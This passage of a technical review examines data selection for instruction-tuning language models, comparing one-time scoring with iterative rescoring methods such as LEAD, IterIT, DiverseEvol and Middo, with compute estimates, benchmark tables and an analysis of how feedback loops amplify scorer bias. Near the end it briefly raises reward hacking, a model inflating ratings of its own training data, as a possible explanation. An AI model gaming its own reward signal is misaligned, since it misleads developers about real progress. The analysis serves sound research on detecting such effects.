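Song and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own definition of good data, but the weights are weak evidence for that. Several indicators overlap, so very different weights could select nearly the same samples, and each trial apparently used only 15 samples as examples. The high weights on perplexity may also overstate its influence. If most perplexities lie between 2 and 10 and one sample has 1,000, rescaling puts the ordinary values between 0 and 0.008, and even a weight of 0.99 barely affects the ranking. Weights also can't be negative, so the search could not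 show that a model learns better from low-perplexity samples.

Using a single set of weights tuned on all three models at once lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, so tailoring the weights to each model seems to matter less than the table suggests. TMAP's selections beat random ones by 3.7 to 4.6 points. But Qwen scored 79.1 before this training and 79.0 after it, and Llama 3 fell from 72.1 to 66.0. The models had already been instruction-tuned, and for these two the best selection only reduced the loss in accuracy.

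Song and colleagues also added DEITA's near-duplicate filter to TMAP. GSM8K accuracy fell by 4.2 points for Mistral, 1.9 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Qwen, but only Mistral's drop is clearly larger than the sampling error. The pool was GSM8K's own training set, which consists of short word problems. Two problems about sharing cookies can have similar embeddings but require different steps, so removing one may discard something the model could have learned from.

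## Rescoring during training or scoring once

Any score that depends on the model being trained goes out of date as the model learns. Static selection relies completely on the earliest scores, and even Yu and colleagues' loop carries them forward in its cluster weights. Rescoring takes extra compute, so it is worth doing only if the new scores noticeably improve the selection.

### How much the rankings change

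*LEAD* compared the top 15,000 samples before training with the top 15,000 in later rounds, from a pool of about 600,000. After one round, 77% of the original samples were still in the top 15,000. The overlap rose to 98% by round 4 and fell to 67% by the end. Nearly all the samples that dropped out after the first round had returned by the fourth, so replacing them early would have been a mistake, judged by the same score.

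IFD seems to change faster. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, found that 55% of the samples in the top 5% by IFD after one epoch of training were not in the top 5% at the start. Some of this turnover may only show that training worked, because a sample's answer becomes easier to predict once the model has trained on it. Turnover among samples the model hasn't seen yet would be more useful to measure, but neither comparison isolates it.

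### What each scoring pass costs

One scoring pass takes about a third as much compute as an epoch of training on the same samples. With *R* scoring passes over a pool of *P* samples, and *E* epochs of training on *D* selected samples, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}} = \frac{PR}{3DE}$$

LEAD's experiments use a pool of 600,000 samples, a selection budget of 15,000 samples and four epochs of training. Scoring the whole pool once would take 3.3 times as much compute as the training, and scoring it ten times would take 33 times as much. A developer could instead use the compute for the training and ten scoring passes to train on about 515,000 random samples, or 86% of the pool.

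*LEAD* reports that a single round of IFD scoring on this pool took 98 GPU-hours. That seems high, because LEAD's own initial pass over the pool took 10.3 hours and IFD needs only two passes, which should take about 20 hours. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured losses for 50,000 to 100,000 samples in about 50 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, 600,000 samples would take 5 to 10 hours. LEAD's reported five- to tenfold saving in total time may therefore come partly from slow implementations of the methods it replaces.

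Even so, the compute needed for repeated passes is an obstacle. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists low compute and stable operation as the advantages of scoring once at scale. *DAiSy* (2026) avoids extra passes in pretraining by using a small linear model to predict which documents will be useful. The language model's ordinary training steps then produce exact scores for the chosen documents, and these scores are used to keep the linear model up to date.

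### How LEAD reuses the training loss

LEAD applies a similar idea to instruction tuning. Training already computes a loss for every sample in a batch, so LEAD uses those losses as scores. Before training, it sorts the pool into seven groups by IFD and uses k-means to divide each group by type of task. Each round then has four steps:

1. Pick one of the seven difficulty groups.
2. Take the samples with the highest scores from each task cluster in that group.
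3. Train the model on them.
4. Use the training losses to update the scores and the group's weight.

The first step uses a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and has to balance the best option so far against ones it has hardly tried. LEAD uses one called EXP3. If group *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and there are *K* groups, its probability is

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

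After training on group *i*, LEAD computes a reward *r* from the fall in its samples' scores and updates the weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{r}{p_i}\right)$$

With seven equally weighted groups and *γ* = 0.05, each group has a probability of 1/7, and a reward of 1 multiplies the chosen group's weight by *e*^0.05, or about 1.05. Dividing by *p*ᵢ gives rarely chosen groups a larger increase to make up for being chosen less often.

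This reward measures progress, which the gap score does not, so a group of questions about obscure court cases that the model can't learn would receive almost no reward.

The term *γ*/*K* gives every group a minimum probability, here about 0.7%. However, as published, LEAD picks the group with the highest *p*ᵢ instead of drawing one at random. Adding the same amount to every group's probability can't change which is highest, so the minimum would have no effect. Anyone who reimplements LEAD should probably draw at random, as EXP3 normally does.

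For the second step, LEAD gives each sample a smoothed loss:

$$u_t(x) = (1-b)\left[\ell_{t-1}(x) + \Delta_t(x)\right] + b\,u_{t-1}(x)$$

Here ℓ is the average loss per token from the latest training step, Δ is an estimate of how much that step's update changed that loss, and *b* is the weight on the sample's previous score. The loss on "Six cookies each." was 0.805. With an estimated drop of 0.105, a previous score of 1.2 and *b* = 0.1, the new score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.75.

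LEAD needs the estimate Δ because training computes the loss before it updates the model. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. LEAD approximates the current gradient by mixing two earlier ones, one from the previous round and one from the last time it chose the same group. The derivation gives an average for a whole set of samples, so Δ shifts all their scores by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

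Despite the name, most of LEAD's "dynamic uncertainty" scores are never remeasured during training. LEAD gets new losses only for the samples it trains on, at most 15,000 of the 600,000. The rest, at least 97.5% of the pool, keep their scores from the initial pass, apart from any estimated adjustment. The updates mainly lower the ranking of samples the model has already learned and help choose the next group. The groups are based on IFD, so every sample needs an IFD score before training. If the target model computes these scores, LEAD saves little computation over IFD selection, but a much smaller model could compute them instead.

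### What LEAD gains

The table shows averages over MMLU, TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), GSM8K and HumanEval. Every selection has 15,000 samples.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.7 | 47.6 | 66.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 58.2 | 48.2 | 67.7 |
| IFD | 58.5 | 46.7 | 65.5 |
| SelectIT | 62.6 | 48.9 | 66.7 |
| LEAD | 66.6 | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Whole pool | 60.3 | 52.5 | 67.3 |

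LEAD beats random selection by 9.0, 10.8 and 6.1 points, but much of this comes from TyDiQA, where it leads by 13 to 29 points. Without TyDiQA, the leads are 4.6, 4.6 and 3.9 points. Models that answer briefly tend to score higher on TyDiQA, as they do on SQuAD.

A more informative experiment keeps LEAD's loop for Llama 3.1 and changes only how it picks samples within a group. The averages below are calculated from the scores in each row. The paper's printed averages, 59.59 for perplexity and 63.56 for current loss, don't match those scores.

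| Samples chosen by | MMLU | TyDiQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| IFD | 64.9 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 70.7 | 60.6 |
| Random draw | 65.1 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Current loss | 64.7 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Smoothed loss | 65.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 77.0 | 66.6 |

Perplexity and IFD again do worse than random selection. The random version of the loop scores 5.7 points higher than ordinary random selection, so more than half of LEAD's 9.0-point advantage must come from the groups, the bandit or the training schedule rather than from scoring individual samples.

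The 5.8-point gap between selecting by perplexity and selecting by current loss is puzzling, because perplexity is calculated from the loss and the two should rank samples identically under the same model. The perplexity scores may come from a different model or from before training, but timing alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since LEAD scored 63.2 when it selected by loss just once, before training.

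LEAD tests rescoring directly by comparing that last result with repeated selection by current loss, which scored 64.3, a gain of 1.2 points. Half of the gain comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The sampling error of the four-test average is roughly 0.9 points for each model, so this difference could easily be chance. Selecting by smoothed loss scored 2.3 points higher than selecting by current loss, which is more promising but surprisingly large for a formula that gives past scores a weight of only 0.1.

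The bandit seems to help by a similar amount. The full method scored 66.6, compared with 63.9 for choosing the difficulty group at random, 64.0 for going from easy to hard, and 64.4 for going from hard to easy. These are single runs too.

A simple control for any such loop is to choose new samples at random during training. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in a framework that runs several selection methods under the same conditions. Llama 3.2 3B scored 43.1% on MMLU when samples were chosen at random during training, 42.9% when they were chosen by loss, and 31.9% after ordinary training on the full dataset. Without the random control, the loss scores would have appeared to be responsible for the 11-point gain over full training.

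### Rescoring a shortlist

Jia and colleagues' method, IterIT, reduces the computation needed for rescoring by using a shortlist. It computes IFD for the whole pool once and keeps the top 15%. Before each later epoch, it recomputes IFD only for this shortlist and selects a training set equal to 5% of the pool. To avoid repetition, it multiplies IFD by a measure of how much new wording each answer would add, much as GraphFilter does for instructions.

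For Alpaca's 52,000 samples and three epochs, this means 67,600 scorings instead of 156,000. Rescoring adds only 30% to the compute needed to score every sample once. But a sample outside the first 15% can never return, even if it becomes more useful later in training, so the method still excludes 85% of the samples based only on the earliest scores.

The training sets change much less than the IFD rankings did. Jia and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity (the number of samples two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them) of 79% between consecutive epochs and 71% between the first and third. Sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their samples, so each epoch kept about 88% of the previous set. The shortlist and the wording measure apparently prevent most of the turnover that motivated the method.

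The table shows averages over seven benchmarks. All selections contain 5% of the data.

| Model and pool | Whole pool | Longest answers | IterIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 47.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 53.6 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 65.2 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
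| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

With Llama 3, IterIT beats the best of the other selection methods by 0.5 to 0.9 points, which is within the sampling error. With the newer Qwen model, the differences almost vanish. There is no random baseline, so these results don't show whether IterIT beats training on a random 5% of the data. When Jia and colleagues fixed the training set before the first epoch, the average score consistently fell.

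### A loop that uses only diversity

Rescoring can also mean updating the distances between samples. *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseEvol, which uses no quality score. It trains a LLaMA 7B model on 100 random samples and embeds the whole pool with that model. It then uses the k-center method to choose 100 more samples and retrains the original model on the larger set. After ten rounds, the set contains 1,100 samples.

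This design isolates the effect of rescoring fairly well because the final model always trains from scratch on the selected set, so training in stages can't explain the difference between selecting once and selecting repeatedly. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the models trained on Dolly, as a percentage of its ratings of ChatGPT.

| Test set | 700 samples, once | 700 samples, repeated | 1,100 samples, once | 1,100 samples, repeated |
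|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| Koala | 58.1 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| WizardLM | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Repeated selection does better in every comparison, by 0.7 to 5.8 points. The results come from a single run on small test sets with an LLM judge, but they are the best evidence here that updating the scores can help. The model that computes the first embeddings has seen only 100 samples, so later embeddings had plenty of room to improve. Repeated selection might not have the same advantage if the embeddings came from a good specialised model.

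The compute DiverseEvol needs is a serious drawback. Its ten embedding passes over Dolly and eleven training runs take about one and a half times as much compute as training on the full dataset for three epochs, if all samples have the same length. Wu and colleagues found that the selected data worked better than the full dataset, but in Xia and colleagues' later tests with larger pools, DiverseEvol did not consistently beat random selection.

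### Rewriting weak samples

Most selection methods throw away samples with low scores, although some of them contain a useful question with a poor answer. Tang and colleagues' method, Middo, keeps such samples in the dataset and rewrites them. After each round of training, it looks for three kinds of problem:

- If the loss is high both before and after training, the sample may be too hard, and Middo simplifies it.
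- If a sample has few close neighbours, Middo generates similar ones.
- If the model gives a sample low ratings for clarity, completeness and factual accuracy, Middo rewrites it.

The cut-offs are a fixed number of standard deviations from the average, so they adjust as the dataset changes. The original base model then trains for one epoch on the updated dataset. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

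| Model and dataset | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 32.5 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 39.0 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 40.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 25.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 34.9 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 34.6 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

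On ordinary Alpaca and WizardLM, most of the improvement comes in the first round. Llama's score on WizardLM peaks in that round, while Mistral's rises by only 1.2 points over the next two. One round of checking and rewriting may therefore give most of the benefit, which weakens the case for repeating the process.

The model in training identifies the weak samples, but GPT-4o-mini rewrites them, so some of the gain comes from a stronger model's text. That share could be large, since having GPT-4o-mini answer every Alpaca instruction once (third row) raised Llama's score from 32.5 to 40.8, a larger gain than three rounds of Middo produced. However, Middo rewrote far fewer samples, and it still raised Llama's score by up to 2.2 points when applied to the dataset that GPT-4o-mini had already answered.

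Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. One of the eight tests, GPQA, consists of difficult four-option science questions, so guessing would give 25%. Llama's GPQA score rose from 12% to 20% in the first round on WizardLM. Scoring this far below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in a form the test could score.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) applies the same objection to preference data, but rewrites the instruction instead of the answer. The model writes two answers to each instruction, and a reward model scores both. If either score is below a threshold, the method revises the instruction and generates new answers, repeating this until both scores reach the threshold or it runs out of attempts.

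Revising and rescoring low-scoring instructions keeps more of the data, but with a fixed threshold, a reward model that gives low scores to all arithmetic answers will make the loop keep revising good arithmetic questions. Repeated attempts also make a bad instruction more likely to pass by mistake. If the chance is 10% on each attempt and the errors are independent, the chance of it passing within five attempts is 41%.

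### How a loop magnifies a bias

A scorer's bias affects static selection once, but its effect can grow with every update in a loop with multiplicative weights. Suppose two clusters are equally useful, each with a real gap of 0.5, but the scorer adds 0.1 to the gap of the cluster with long reference answers. One update of Yu and colleagues' rule raises that cluster's share from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. If the gaps don't change, every update multiplies the ratio of its weight to the other cluster's by 1.2, and its share reaches 86% after ten updates.

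The bias grows faster if the real gaps shrink while the preference for length remains. If training halves the real gap after each update, the ratio between the two measured gaps rises from 1.2 to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. The table shows the long cluster's share in this case, together with two possible remedies.

| After update | Constant real gap | Halving real gap | Halving, with a floor | Halving, without carry-over |
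|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| 2 | 59% | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% | 78% | 72% |

The floor gives each cluster at least 10% of the draws, using the same formula as EXP3 with *γ* = 0.2, and the adjusted weights carry into the next update. Without carry-over, each update multiplies the original equal weights by the latest gaps, so old errors don't accumulate. Removing carry-over works better than the floor here, but neither removes the bias.

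The gap score partly corrects for the scorer's length bias. Once the model also writes long answers, the scorer adds the same bonus to both sides of the gap and the bias cancels. But by then the loop has trained the model to write long answers, whether or not they are better.

When a model rates its own training data, the scorer changes along with the data. Tang and colleagues report that Middo's self-ratings improved from round to round. The data may have become better, or each new model may simply have given higher ratings to text like its training data. Llama's benchmark scores fell slightly after the first round on WizardLM and clearly after the third on Alpaca. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof of it, because too much rewriting could also harm a dataset even if the ratings were unbiased. Tang and colleagues list the spread of existing biases as a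 limitation of their method.

### Keeping a loop under control

Giving each cluster a minimum weight prevents a few bad early scores from eliminating it. In a pool with hundreds of clusters, it makes sense to set this minimum relative to each cluster's size, for example at half its proportional share, so that tiny clusters aren't overrepresented. Filling part of every batch at random, as Jain and colleagues did with half of their final selection, has a similar effect and needs no clusters.

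Another option is to penalise repetition directly. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, add three terms to a sample's usefulness *u*:

$$s(x) = u(x) + \lambda c(x) + \eta p(x) - \rho a(x)$$

The term *c* rewards samples unlike those already selected, *p* rewards similarity to a small set of likely future tasks, and *a* penalises choosing the same kind of sample again. The experiment trained a model on several subjects in turn. Compared with random selection, choosing by quality raised the score on the current subject from 58.2 to 61.1, but it lowered the score on unfamiliar tests from 54.0 to 50.2 and made the model forget more of what it had learned earlier. With the extra terms, the model scored 61.4 on the current subject and 58.2 on the unfamiliar tests.

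These numbers should be read with caution because the paper describes the model only as an open one of about 8 billion parameters and lists candidate datasets without saying exactly which it used. The term *p* also gives the method information about future tasks that random selection doesn't have. The argument is still plausible, since a selection that helps with one subject can leave out samples that would preserve performance on another.

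Developers need a held-out check after each round to detect when the scorer has gone wrong, because none of these measures can do so. The check can use questions with known answers or a judge from a different model family. If the loop's score rises while the held-out result stays flat or falls, the loop should stop. Recording the language, source and average length of each batch takes almost no compute and may reveal the cause.

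The check needs enough questions to detect the changes between rounds. At around 50% accuracy, 500 questions give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than most of Middo's changes after the first round. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 questions. The developer should also choose the best round on one set of questions and report its result on another. Wu and colleagues reported DiverseEvol's main results at whichever training size scored best on each test, and Tang and colleagues chose Middo's best round on the same benchmarks they used to compare it with other methods. Because these results were the best of several rounds, some of the reported gain is probably luck.
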